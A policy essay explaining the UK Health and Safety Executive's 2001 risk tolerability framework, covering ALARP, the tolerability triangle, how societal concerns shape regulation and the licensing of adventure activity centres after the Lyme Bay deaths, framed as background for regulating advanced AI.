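# Public concern as a reason to regulate when measured risk is low: the UK's 2001 safety framework and advanced AI

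## How British safety regulation weighs risk against cost

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks arising from work in Great Britain, including risks that work imposes on the public. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), referred to here as the 2001 framework, explains how HSE decides what to regulate and how strictly. Much of the framework deals with how likely a hazard is to kill someone and what it would cost to reduce that risk. HSE also considers the "societal concerns" a hazard raises, meaning threats that affect society at large and could damage the institutions meant to protect people. These concerns can lead to strict regulation even where the measured risk to any one person is low. There is a long-running argument in British safety policy about whether they should, and a version of it now arises over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose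 AI systems and their expected successors.

### Duties and their limits

The basic law is the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, which grew out of a review by a committee under Lord Robens. The committee concluded that Britain could not make work safe by adding detailed regulations and hiring more inspectors to enforce them, and that the people who create risks should have the main responsibility for controlling them. The Act therefore puts broad duties on employers, manufacturers, people in charge of premises and others (together, "duty holders"), and mostly leaves them to work out how to comply. Where a hazard could have severe consequences, regulations often go further and may require the operator to obtain a licence or submit a safety case, a document that sets out the dangers and the measures against them.

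Most of the broad duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", since nobody can guarantee absolute safety. The standard is usually called ALARP, after the related phrase "as low as reasonably practicable". Its meaning comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a court case that predates the Act. In HSE's summary of the ruling, the risk is weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The duty holder may stop only where the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must prove that it is. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. HSE leaves the firm's ability to pay out of the comparison, so a struggling company must take the same precautions as a rich competitor.

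Few employers ever explicitly compare risk with cost. HSE expects them to follow good practice, as set out in codes, standards and official guidance, and assumes that whoever adopted the practice weighed the two properly at the time. The explicit comparison matters mainly for big investments where no good practice exists yet.

The law sets no figure for when a cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. In the 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), HSE described a sliding scale on which employers must spend proportionately more to reduce a higher risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, quotes a judge on the UK's highest court who in 2011 called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), a policy paper from March,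 ministers left the tolerability framework alone but complained that the nuclear sector had come to apply it too cautiously. They promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the industry, aiming to finish by the end of the year. A separate panel was to clarify the framework's risk terms for the sector by June. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that at the end of September the Centre for British Progress found clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late.

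This approach depends on the distinction between hazard and risk, two words people often use interchangeably. For HSE, a hazard is something's intrinsic potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. A tank of flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it stands, but how much risk it creates depends on the tank, the staff and who lives nearby.

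In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal ruled that "risks", in the section of the 1974 Act that protects the public, conveys "the idea of the possibility of danger", so prosecutors need not show actual danger. The ruling made it harder for defendants to rely on an accident having been improbable, even though the Act refers to risks and never to hazards. HSE cited it to defend a practice that some had challenged, in which it may set probability aside and regulate the hazard where the consequences would be especially serious or the likelihood is very uncertain.

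### The tolerability triangle

A balancing test on its own allows almost any level of danger if the precaution is expensive enough. HSE made this objection in 2001 and also criticised the obvious alternatives. Fixed limits meant to protect everyone tend to push regulators towards worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. A rule always requiring the best available technology would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

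The framework combines all these approaches in a triangular diagram with three regions. Hazards that create greater individual risk and societal concerns sit higher in the triangle. Individual risk, for which HSE gave figures, is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a person with a specified relationship to it.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What HSE does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Rules the activity out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
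| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Requires duty holders to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable and to keep it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Seldom asks for more, though the legal duty remains |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society will live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that it is under proper control. Some of the people exposed may still not agree to it. In 1992 HSE contrasted a tolerable risk with an acceptable one, which people will take "pretty well as it is".

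In 1999 about 1 person in 97 in the United Kingdom died from all causes, and about 1 in 16,800 died in road accidents. A yearly risk of one in a million adds almost nothing to these risks. A worker who spent forty years at the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have roughly a 4% chance of dying from the job, but hardly any industry comes near that limit. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture and related trades. HSE conceded that the limits "rarely bite", partly because it had derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. In practice, regulation therefore relies mostly on ALARP.

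The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually calculates individual risk for a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site. This prevents an employer from bringing each worker's risk below any limit by replacing the workforce every few months. HSE also uses a hypothetical resident when it advises on new housing near chemical plants, where its thresholds are much tighter. It advises against most significant developments if that resident's risk exceeds 10 in a million a year, and raises no safety objection if the risk is below 1 in a million.

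### What a small gain in safety is worth

Regulating risks in the tolerable region may require comparing deaths with money. HSE does this using the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which was about £1 million in 2001 and came from the transport department's appraisal of road schemes. The VPF adds up what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and is not the price of a life or the amount a court would award for one. If people would pay an average of £10 each to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

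Suppose a plant employs 2,000 people, each with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 from vehicles on the site. An automatic braking system, which no existing good practice requires, would halve that risk for ten years. It would prevent 2,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one over the ten years, a benefit valued at £1 million. If the system costs £800,000, the benefit exceeds the cost. At £1.5 million it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the plant would probably still have to install it under ALARP, because a cost 50% above the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. At £50 million the plant could refuse with some confidence. The obligation ends somewhere between those two costs, and the framework has no formula for finding where. HSE says only that the size of the bias towards safety depends on the circumstances of the case.

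A real appraisal would also count injuries and discount future costs and benefits. HSE used a discount rate of 6% a year but raised the value of safety by 4% a year to keep pace with incomes. Over ten years, these two adjustments reduce the £1 million by about a tenth.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes little adjustment for fear in its value of preventing a fatality (VPF). It doubled the VPF for deaths from cancer because it believed that people would pay more to avoid them. In 2001 it applied no other premium, and it planned research to check the cancer one. HSE considers other public concerns after the calculation, when it decides whether political or equity considerations justify a measure that the figures alone would not support.

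### From one reactor to every workplace

The triangle began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He added that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE later recalled that, until then, most discussion of industrial risk had been among experts, many of whom thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. HSE published a document in response in February 1988 and the public's comments on it that November. A second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely, and HSE revised it in 1992.

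The 1992 edition already considered people's dread of certain hazards. HSE observed that people seemed readier to tolerate sudden death from electricity at home, which then killed 40 people a year, than a more insidious hazard such as poisoning. It also accepted that some people object to an activity on ethical grounds and may doubt what experts tell them about it. HSE said society should use public discussion, representative institutions and the law to decide whether to run major risks, as it does for other matters that redistribute large benefits and costs.

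HSE was by then applying the approach to other major industrial risks, and in May 1999 it issued a discussion draft that covered everything under the 1974 Act. It received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. The final version of 2001 put more emphasis on risk assessment, to dispel any impression that HSE was moving away from it. But the vertical axis of the final triangle showed both individual risk and societal concerns, whereas the 1992 text had described the regions by level of risk.

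In the preface, HSE explained why it published the document. Public concern over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, the cattle disease that caused a fatal brain disease in people), railway safety after a run of fatal train accidents, and food safety had "intensified the call for openness" about how regulators decide. HSE cited BSE and the railways as reasons to explain its decisions, but it drew on research into how people see risk to support the idea that public attitudes should help shape those decisions.

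### Why some risks frighten people more than others

Psychologists had been asking people to rate hazards on numerical scales, a method called psychometrics. HSE cites one such study, "How safe is safe enough?" (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. HSE concluded from it that people's view of a man-made hazard depends heavily on how well they understand the process, how fairly the danger is distributed, how far they can control their own exposure and whether they chose it. Dread also affects their view. In 1992 HSE had reported several explanations for the fear of radiation: it harms people without their feeling it, it can cause cancer, and it can injure unborn children.

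A yearly probability of death captures none of these qualities, so people who know the correct figures can still react quite differently to two hazards with the same probability. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that some patterns of perception conflict with formal reasoning, while others express legitimate concern about things the technical concept of risk leaves out.

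"The Social Amplification of Risk" tries to explain why risks that experts assess as minor sometimes set off enormous public reactions. It borrows a model from communications theory, in which an event gives off signals that pass through "stations": the scientist who reports the assessment, the agency in charge, the news media, campaign groups, friends and neighbours. Each station filters and interprets the signals, attaches values to them and passes on an altered message. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions affect house prices, insurance costs, regulation and sometimes other technologies.

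Their leading example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. An assessment that counted only deaths, injuries and damaged property would have missed most of those costs.

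The people and institutions that pass on information about a risk can also reduce public concern about it. Kasperson and colleagues listed smoking, driving without seat belts and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, as serious hazards in which the public took little interest. HSE's tables put the yearly risk of death from radon-induced lung cancer at 1 in 29,000, more than thirty times the broadly acceptable level. Official scientists are also part of this process. In 1984, amid intense public worry about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused on those two routes when it assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but from the start the public heard about contaminated food and water and not about the air.

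Kasperson and colleagues presented their model as an early framework and left open whether it could ever predict which risks would provoke an outcry. They also concluded that no "true" risk exists apart from a socially distorted one, and they saw amplification as partly correcting assessments that leave too much out. HSE used the model more cautiously, to explain how coverage of an airline crash can raise or lower public awareness of the danger, and it continued to defend risk assessment as often essential to its decisions.

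## What the 2001 framework says about societal concerns

In paragraph 25 of the 2001 framework, HSE concluded from research on how people see risk that hazards cause two kinds of concern. Individual concerns are about what a hazard might do to people, their families and the things they value. Societal concerns are about threats to society which "could have adverse repercussions for the institutions responsible" for protecting people. HSE gave Parliament and the government of the day as examples of those institutions.

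This definition depends on what would happen to the authorities after the harm occurred, rather than on what frightens the public. HSE had in mind hazards that could "provoke a socio-political response", and its typical examples were nuclear power, railway travel and the genetic modification of organisms. It reserved the term "societal risk" for a subset of societal concerns, those about many people dying in a single event.

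### Worrying hazards and lost trust

In paragraph 26, HSE listed features that hazards causing societal concern tend to share. They could kill many people at once. Most people find it hard to judge the danger intuitively. Vulnerable groups, such as children, may be exposed. The risks and benefits tend to fall unevenly between groups or over time, so that a later generation bears more of the risk. HSE thought people were more averse to such hazards and more likely to insist on strict regulation. Familiar hazards that people take on voluntarily, and that affect one person at a time, seldom cause societal concern. The state often regulates those too, and HSE gave bungee jumping as an example.

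HSE wrote in paragraph 27 that a disaster might make people stop trusting the company, the regulator and the government, however unlikely the disaster had been and "even if current provisions and arrangements were very good". It explained in paragraphs 49 and 50 why this matters to a safety regulator. Many modern risks are nearly impossible to avoid. For example, someone who refuses to travel by car or plane may lose out on jobs. Most people also cannot assess a chemical whose effects take years to appear. They depend on bodies such as HSE, which cannot reassure them unless they trust it, so on this argument a loss of trust harms the public too.

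A hazard can threaten public trust even when nobody is anxious about it. Suppose a well-run chemical store stands near a town, and the neighbours have never given it much thought. An explosion would still badly damage confidence in whoever had approved the site, and under paragraph 27 that prospect can justify stricter controls now. HSE called such decisions "intensely political" and said a prime consideration is how much to spend on controlling the hazard relative to the total harm society would suffer if the event happened. As worded, that comparison leaves out the probability of the event, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include.

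### Dread, distrust, unfairness and moral objection

HSE never listed the grounds for societal concern in one place, but four of them recur through the document.

Paragraph 134 discusses dread as a problem of measurement. To add up or compare the risks from different hazards, HSE would need to know how much more weight to give a child's death than an elderly person's. It would need similar weights for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, and for the fear of harming future generations irreversibly. It said no generally agreed values existed. HSE therefore accepted that dread matters but, apart from doubling the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for cancer deaths, had no way to include it in the figures.

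In paragraph 21, HSE reported a theory that people's idea of a risk includes not only physical harm but also how far they trust the company or the regulator to control the danger. HSE noted that some had used the theory to explain why good risk assessments often fail to reassure anyone. Every assessment rests on assumptions, for instance about how to value risks against benefits or what to leave out of the study, and people who reject the assumptions may dismiss the result as illegitimate or irrelevant. HSE's example was the controversy over a proposal to dispose of the Brent Spar oil platform in the ocean. In paragraph 27, HSE treated distrust as something the regulator must try to prevent, so distrust is both a source of societal concern and a result of the disasters that people are concerned about.

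In paragraph 47, HSE returned to the uneven spread of risks and benefits, one of the features in paragraph 26. It described a growing tendency to demand a justification for risks that affect some people more than others, such as those from a new chemical plant or waste site, and gave toxic waste as an example of a threat to future generations. In paragraph 132 it added that a hazard may pose quite a low average risk but still fall unfairly on the young, the elderly or people who are particularly susceptible to it. Because an average does not show this unfairness, decision-makers have to consider it separately.

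Moral objection is the hardest of the four to reconcile with calculation. In paragraph 34 HSE reported that people now routinely asked regulators to consider fairness and ethics, including whether it was right to adopt policies without regard to the survival of species. It conceded that traditional scientific methods could not readily verify such values, and that techniques for considering them were at an early stage. In paragraph 120 it criticised decisions based only on costs and benefits, partly because some people think it is morally unacceptable to create certain hazards at all. Paragraph 146, on bans, puts that belief into practice.

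In paragraph 54, HSE named three particularly important influences on its approach, including the need to widen the meaning of "risk" to cover ethical, economic and social considerations. But it also rejected some critics' campaign against risk assessment. The critics argued, among other things, that an assessment often reduces a complex issue to a single number and so deals poorly with societal concerns and trust. HSE replied that the results should "inform rather than to dictate decisions", as one factor among many.

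### From the agenda to a ban

A societal concern can affect regulation at several stages, beginning with the decision to look at a problem. In paragraph 64, HSE listed the main ways in which issues reach it, including accident statistics, news of hazards from new technologies, complaints about unnecessary burdens, political moves in Europe and public "perceptions that there is a problem to be addressed". An issue can therefore reach HSE before anyone has been hurt. Where public perception and objective analysis differ on whether a problem exists, HSE may reconsider whether the issue is its responsibility. It sometimes publishes a discussion document to look for a workable option.

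HSE then studies the hazard. If it is a familiar workplace danger with no stigma, HSE concentrates on the risk to each individual that remains once controls are in place. If it is new and unfamiliar and could set off a political reaction, the extent of societal concern is "likely to be a major consideration" in deciding whether to regulate (paragraph 79). HSE notes that most occupational hazards are of the familiar kind (paragraph 141). An inspector dealing with ladders or forklift trucks can usually ignore societal concerns.

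Under paragraph 94, HSE also gives more weight to the consequences of an accident where the hazard is likely to raise societal concerns, for instance because it could affect future generations or cause a major explosion in a built-up area. HSE already sets probability aside where the likelihood is very uncertain, and in a chart in Appendix 1 it gives the "need to address societal concerns" as another reason for emphasising consequences. Strong concern can therefore have the same effect as uncertainty about the likelihood, even where engineers may have excellent data on, for example, how often a storage tank beside a housing estate would fail.

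Societal concerns probably have their greatest practical effect through Appendix 2, which lists HSE's options for new measures in the order HSE considers them. The least intrusive is to rely on the general duties in the 1974 Act and the legal requirement to assess risks. HSE may decide that this is not enough if societal concerns mean that "some explicit form of action is needed (politically or to allay public fears)". It can then issue guidance, which is not law. The next option is an Approved Code of Practice. If an employer is tried for breaking safety law and has ignored the relevant part of a code, it must show that it complied with the law in some other way. The options after that are goal-setting regulations, which fix an objective but leave the method largely open, and then prescriptive regulations, which also specify the method.

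HSE gave the same reason for going beyond guidance, codes and goal-setting regulations: "the need to address societal concerns requires more". The only other reason it repeated at each of these steps was the demands of European directives or international conventions. If HSE still wants more control, it can require operators to notify it of the hazard, submit a safety case or, most stringently, obtain a licence. It generally uses these measures last because they take a lot of resources. The procedure does not require the measured risk to rise before regulation gets stricter. When the government licensed outdoor activity centres for young people, HSE acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low.

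In paragraph 147, HSE said that a regulator can often allay societal concerns by introducing progressively stricter measures, which reassure the public that someone is controlling the risk properly. It gave this as a reason why bans are rare.

When reassurance fails, HSE may consider a ban. Paragraph 146 covers two situations. In the first, the risk is so high and so hard to control that no measure would work reliably, as with 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns from solid to vapour. In the second, experts may think the available controls are adequate but society disagrees, either because most people expect that somebody will not always follow them or because people doubt that anyone should run the risk at all. HSE places such an activity in the unacceptable region of the triangle and considers prohibiting it. It knew of very few outright bans on this basis, and gave as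 its example the ban on employing young people in certain work with lead.

HSE would accept two objections from the public here. One is doubt about whether anyone should run a risk, which is a moral judgement that experts have no special authority to overrule. The other is a prediction that people will break the rules. It may be right, because workers who have watched colleagues take shortcuts could easily know more about how people behave than the engineer who designed the safeguard.

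In paragraph 132, HSE noted that a high individual risk nearly always causes societal concern, but that a hazard can cause great concern even when the individual risk is quite low. It added that such concerns "often play a far greater role" than the numerical limits in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

### What HSE will not do for public opinion

HSE was also wary of following public opinion too closely. In paragraph 51 it described the pressure on regulators to act quickly when graphic images have shaped people's idea of the harm, and it warned that "regulating slavishly on such occasions is not the answer". It added that regulating in response to a passing change in values "carries heavy penalties". This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because regulators recognise the mistake, as HSE put it, "with hindsight", which officials facing an outcry do not have. They can delay, but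 public trust may suffer while they wait (paragraph 27).

HSE's remit sets a firmer limit. People sometimes press a safety regulator to act when their real objection is to a ruined view, or to the effect of a new airport on house prices. Under paragraph 68, HSE may advise that such disputes belong elsewhere in "the political and democratic system", or it may look at the safety measures and leave politicians to decide whether the activity should go ahead. It took the second course with nuclear power, considering what safeguards the stations needed and leaving Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. Similarly, when HSE considers safety investment on the railways, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service.

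Paragraphs 68 and 146 are in some tension. HSE leaves it to politicians to decide whether an activity should exist, yet it will consider banning one because society doubts that it should. Paragraph 146 partly resolves this by requiring that society's view be "established through existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms", so an opinion poll or a newspaper campaign would presumably not be enough. But "regulatory mechanisms" include HSE's own public consultations, whose respondents are self-selected.

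Under paragraph 7 of Appendix 3, duty holders need only take the measures that regulations and the associated guidance specify for dealing with societal concerns. A chemical company, for example, does not have to find out what its neighbours dread or judge how much extra safety their dread justifies, because HSE makes that judgement when it writes the rules.

Operators of major hazard sites, such as large chemical plants, must comply with the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance on the consequences of major accidents, HSE says that the test of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". When operators decide whether a precaution costs too much, they must therefore allow for the size of the possible disaster, which is the part of societal concerns that an engineer can count.

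### Fifty deaths in one accident

Mass death is also the only kind of societal concern for which HSE proposed a numerical limit. In paragraph 136, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

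Suppose a plant is exactly at this limit, its one possible accident would kill exactly 50 people, and 10,000 people live nearby, all equally likely to be among the dead. Each resident's yearly risk is then:

1/5,000 × 50/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

The risk to an individual is at the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, near the bottom of the triangle. But judged by the frequency of the accident, the plant is near the top, because any increase would make it intolerable.

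Which limit the plant reaches first depends on how many people live nearby. If 100 people did, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by the accident (1/5,000 × 50/100), which is HSE's limit for members of the public. With more than 100 neighbours, each person's risk is lower, so the plant reaches the limit for mass deaths first. A cost-benefit analysis would justify spending only about £10,000 a year to remove the danger completely. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years average out at one a century, and this figure assumes £1 million for each death prevented.

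HSE developed the criterion using FN curves, which show how often accidents might kill N or more people for each value of N and let a regulator compare industrial accidents with natural disasters. HSE based the limit of tolerability on a political judgment about Canvey Island in the Thames, where people lived close to a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements to the installations, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. HSE cautioned that it might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and said that some of its criteria were under review.

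The Canvey decision may partly reflect the cost of requiring further safety improvements, because ministers were deciding about installations that already existed. Making existing sites safer can be expensive, whereas refusing permission for housing near a chemical plant costs relatively little, so HSE applies tighter standards to proposed housing.

A limit for accidents that kill 50 people does not show how to treat a site where some accidents would kill 3 people and others 300. In 2002 Hirst and Carter published a method, developed at HSE, for producing a quick score. The starting point is the expected number of deaths a year. If f(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people, this is the sum of f(N) × N over all values of N. It treats one accident that kills 100 people exactly like 100 accidents that kill one person each. Hirst and Carter thought this failed to reflect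 society's strong reaction to occasional disasters and its "quiet tolerance" of frequent small accidents. They therefore raised the number of deaths to a power:

score = sum of f(N) × N^1.4

An accident that kills 50 people then counts as about 239 separate deaths, nearly five times its actual toll. With an exponent of 2, it would count as 2,500. Some earlier writers had used exponents as high as 2 or 3, but Okrent, whom Hirst and Carter cited, warned in 1981 that the higher values would rule out many existing technologies.

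Hirst and Carter chose an exponent of 1.4 by looking at its effects. In their examples, it multiplied the expected number of deaths by 1.9 for a site whose worst accident would kill 10 people, by 3.6 for a worst accident of 100 deaths, and by 6.9 for one of 1,000. These factors are lower than those for a single accident of the same size because most sites could also have smaller accidents. Hirst and Carter expected the factor to stay between 1 and 10 in the great majority of cases, and considered this reasonable.

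Michael Spackman, of the consultancy National Economic Research Associates, objected that Hirst and Carter had no evidence of what the public would think reasonable. They had relied on the widely held view that large accidents deserve extra weight, without showing whether or how people's own preferences reflect it. Spackman called the exponent "a pure example of policy determined by expert opinion". His criticism appears in a review of societal concerns that HSE had commissioned, which forms the last part of *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (2007), by Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues.

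Bigger accidents attract more attention, but that may be a poor reason to give the deaths they cause extra weight. Spackman quoted a member of the House of Lords who, in 2003, recalled asking a minister why the government put a higher value on each death when many people died together. The minister replied that ministers disliked the publicity, which the peer thought "about the worst possible reason". Spackman also agreed with the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that a multiplier wrongly treats societal concern as a magnified form of individual concern. A larger exponent does not measure people's anger about how a company behaved.

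Spackman nevertheless thought it reasonable to give extra weight to accidents that attract great publicity. Such accidents lead to public inquiries, legal costs, lost business and sometimes excessive regulation, all of which cost society money. Researchers could estimate these costs from past disasters, but Spackman doubted that they would rise with the number of deaths according to any simple power law.

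The lack of evidence about public preferences is a more serious problem for the exponent than for the limit of 1 in 5,000. Elected politicians accepted the risk at Canvey, and Parliament had discussed it, although they were judging only one place. The exponent of 1.4 had no comparable public backing, and there is almost no evidence that it measures how much more the public minds a large accident. It may still be useful for deciding which sites to examine first, since Hirst and Carter offered the method as a rough but rapid indication.

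### Whose concerns are they?

Spackman also found the definition of societal concerns ambiguous. HSE defined them by their effect on institutions, but in practice the term covers nearly everything relevant to a safety decision apart from individual risk, much of which does no damage to institutions. Most people in Britain agree, for example, that children deserve more protection than adults, and this causes the authorities no trouble. HSE's upper limits on individual risk are also a shared ethical judgement of this kind.

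The boundary between societal and individual concerns is also doubtful. HSE treated choice and control as individual concerns, since people resent risks that others impose on them. Spackman thought they were mainly societal concerns. Choice and control seem to make little difference to how much people would pay to reduce a risk to themselves, but a large difference to whether people think the state should regulate it.

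Spackman's sharpest criticism was about blame. HSE's official reason for worrying about "adverse repercussions" is that a loss of trust makes regulation less effective. Spackman accepted this but observed that HSE had left a parallel reason "unspoken", which is that such repercussions embarrass governments and agencies. Ministers mostly want to avoid trouble over safety at work, and any institution in the public eye tries to avoid blame. Spackman also doubted that lost trust had done much practical harm to workplace safety regulation. Food and medicine seemed different, because the government's handling of BSE had probably made it harder to reassure parents later about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

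The definition gives odd results if a regulator takes it literally. An unfair risk borne by people with no political influence might never cause repercussions for anyone in authority, so it would not qualify as a societal concern. Yet unfairness is one of the features HSE listed in the next paragraph. A groundless scare could qualify if it threatened a minister's career. HSE's wider discussion of fairness and ethics suggests it intended neither result.

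Spackman therefore proposed splitting societal concerns into five kinds, because each calls for a different response.

| Kind of concern | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ethical preferences | Giving children more protection than adults | Identify them and allow for them in policy |
| Institutional self-interest | A monopoly supplier that cites safety to win approval for an investment | Consider the evidence but generally disregard the motive |
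| Single-interest objectives | A victims' group that campaigns to eliminate one hazard | Separate good evidence from bad, and consider costs and other hazards |
| Conflicting ethical world views | Disputes over genetically modified crops or nuclear waste | Form a view of the public good and argue for it |
| Public anger or anxiety | Alarm over BSE, or the brief scare in 2002 about acrylamide in cooked food | Bring the discussion back to evidence and shared aims |

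Under this scheme, only shared ethical preferences should influence policy directly. Anger may still be justified, as Spackman thought the early alarm over BSE was, but the regulator should respond to it with evidence and better communication. A public outcry will often mix several of these kinds of concern. Parents may campaign about one danger because a child has died, and most of the country may share their belief that children need special protection. A regulator can use the scheme to separate that shared belief from the reaction to one death, but doing so takes time.

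Taking account of societal concerns also depends on finding out what the wider public thinks, not just its most vocal members. Spackman described a study by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin of nine British systems for regulating risks, including dangerous dogs and pesticide residues. The influence of organised interests explained the size and style of these systems better than public opinion did. Many regulators told the researchers that responding to opinion meant listening to protesters and organised critics. If HSE's officials thought the same way, they could easily treat the concerns of organised campaigners as "societal concerns".

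To remedy this, Spackman suggested that HSE state its ultimate aim, which it did not appear to have done. Spackman's working assumption was that HSE aimed to regulate according to people's "informed and considered preferences", subject to some "obvious constraints". These included "protecting Ministers from embarrassment", so even this proposal made some allowance for avoiding blame.

### The framework's standing in 2026

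HSE has archived the 2001 document but kept its principles. At the end of July 2024, HSE still presented the document on its website as a description of how HSE makes decisions. By 30 June 2025, HSE was directing readers to a copy in the National Archive and turning the tolerability framework, including the triangle, into web pages, with "no intent to change the principles". It was also reviewing the guidelines, also from 2001, that its inspectors use to judge whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

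Other official guidance still relies on the same ideas. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* repeats the rule that decisions on tolerability must take account of both individual risk and societal concerns. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates nuclear safety, prepared its own framework with a contribution from HSE, and the tolerability of risk is central to it.

In its current account of how it regulates, HSE also says that "public concerns and government priorities" can prompt a review of legislation, as can new evidence about a risk or a change in technology. It adds that some activities "of societal concern" could create a high risk if managed badly, and that nobody may carry them out without its consent.

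## Licensing outdoor activity centres after the Lyme Bay deaths

On 22 March 1993 four teenagers from a Plymouth school died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England, on a trip run by a commercial activity centre. Parliament responded by requiring such centres to hold a licence. HSE uses the case in its 2001 framework to show how societal factors "can sometimes dominate considerations of individual risk and cost benefit".

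*Fatal catalogue of ‘simple errors’*, in the education magazine Tes, describes how members of the party lost consciousness from cold and exhaustion while mistakes by the coastguard delayed their rescue. Nine months earlier, two former instructors had written to the managing director, Peter Kite, to complain that the centre provided no flares, tow ropes or first-aid kits and put too many children with each instructor. They warned him that he could one day be "trying to explain why someone's son or daughter is not coming home".

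In late 1994 a court jailed Kite for three years for manslaughter and fined the company £60,000. According to The Independent's *Boss is jailed over canoe deaths*, this was believed to be the first major conviction for corporate manslaughter in Britain. The judge called for more control and supervision. Dore (1994), in *Negligence that ended in deaths*, reported widespread calls for tighter regulation after the verdict.

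Activity centre operators already had a general duty under the 1974 Act to protect their customers. Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, shows that a minister pointed this out in June 1993. Wales had had a voluntary accreditation scheme since 1992, and Hansard (1994) records that an English committee had agreed a code of practice and planned pilot inspections for that summer. But David Jamieson, the MP who represented the bereaved parents, wanted compulsory licensing and introduced a bill. Parliament passed it as the Activity Centres (Young Persons' Safety) Act 1995, and the Adventure Activities Licensing Regulations 1996 came into force that April.

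Licensing is the strictest control HSE considers short of a ban. The consultation paper on the new regulations acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low. It also said that formal licensing was normally for activities that could endanger large numbers of people if badly managed, such as making explosives, running nuclear installations and some work with asbestos. Respondents wanted the controls anyway. HSE suggested that this was because society expects "a very high standard of care" from organisations that help young people develop by giving them challenges to overcome.

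Anthony Steen, a Conservative MP, called the scheme a "priceless example" of over-regulation and said that nobody had died in any of the activities to be licensed except at Lyme Bay (Hansard, 1996). The minister, James Paice, accepted this but hoped "that we do not have to wait for deaths before we legislate". He added that HSE's study of activity centres had found 175 relatively serious accidents in two years. HSE expected the scheme to cost the industry less than £9 million over ten years. In 2001, HSE used £1 million as the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). At that value, the scheme would have to prevent up to nine deaths over the ten years to cover its cost, or fewer if it also prevented injuries.

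### What a licence covers

Anyone who sells certain activities to people under 18 needs a licence. HSE's *The adventure activities licensing scheme legislation*, its current guidance, lists four groups of activities:

- caving, except in show caves and tourist mines open to the public
- climbing on natural features, but not on purpose-built walls
- trekking, including pony trekking and off-road cycling, on remote moorland or high ground
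- watersports on the sea, tidal waters, or large or rough inland waters

Schools do not need a licence to run activities for their own pupils, and voluntary groups such as the Scouts do not need one for their members. The scheme also excludes children accompanied by a parent. High ropes courses need no licence, whatever the participants' age.

HSE's *Proposed replacement for the licensing regime for adventure activities* (2011) describes how the scheme worked after fifteen years. A typical inspection took about four hours and generally included watching an activity. Inspectors could grant a licence for up to three years, depending on factors such as risk, the size of the operation and staff turnover. According to the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' response, *Discussion document as part of the review of the Adventure Activities Licensing* (2018), applicants had to supply details of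 their operating procedures, staff training, supervision and first-aid qualifications, and explain how they checked staff competence.

A licence cost £715, or about £390 a year on average because most lasted more than one year. Fees and the time spent on inspections cost providers about £540,000 a year, and HSE spent another £560,000, so the scheme cost about £1.1 million a year.

The licensing authority could grant, refuse and revoke licences and look into complaints, but it had few other powers. According to the Scottish Government's *Consultation on developing a safety system for Adventure Activities in Scotland* (2012), it could not investigate accidents or issue enforcement notices. HSE and local councils did both under the 1974 Act.

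### Did licensing save lives?

Between 1996 and 2011, one young person died during a licensable activity, in 2005. Steen counted four deaths before licensing, all in one accident, but did not say how many years the count covered.

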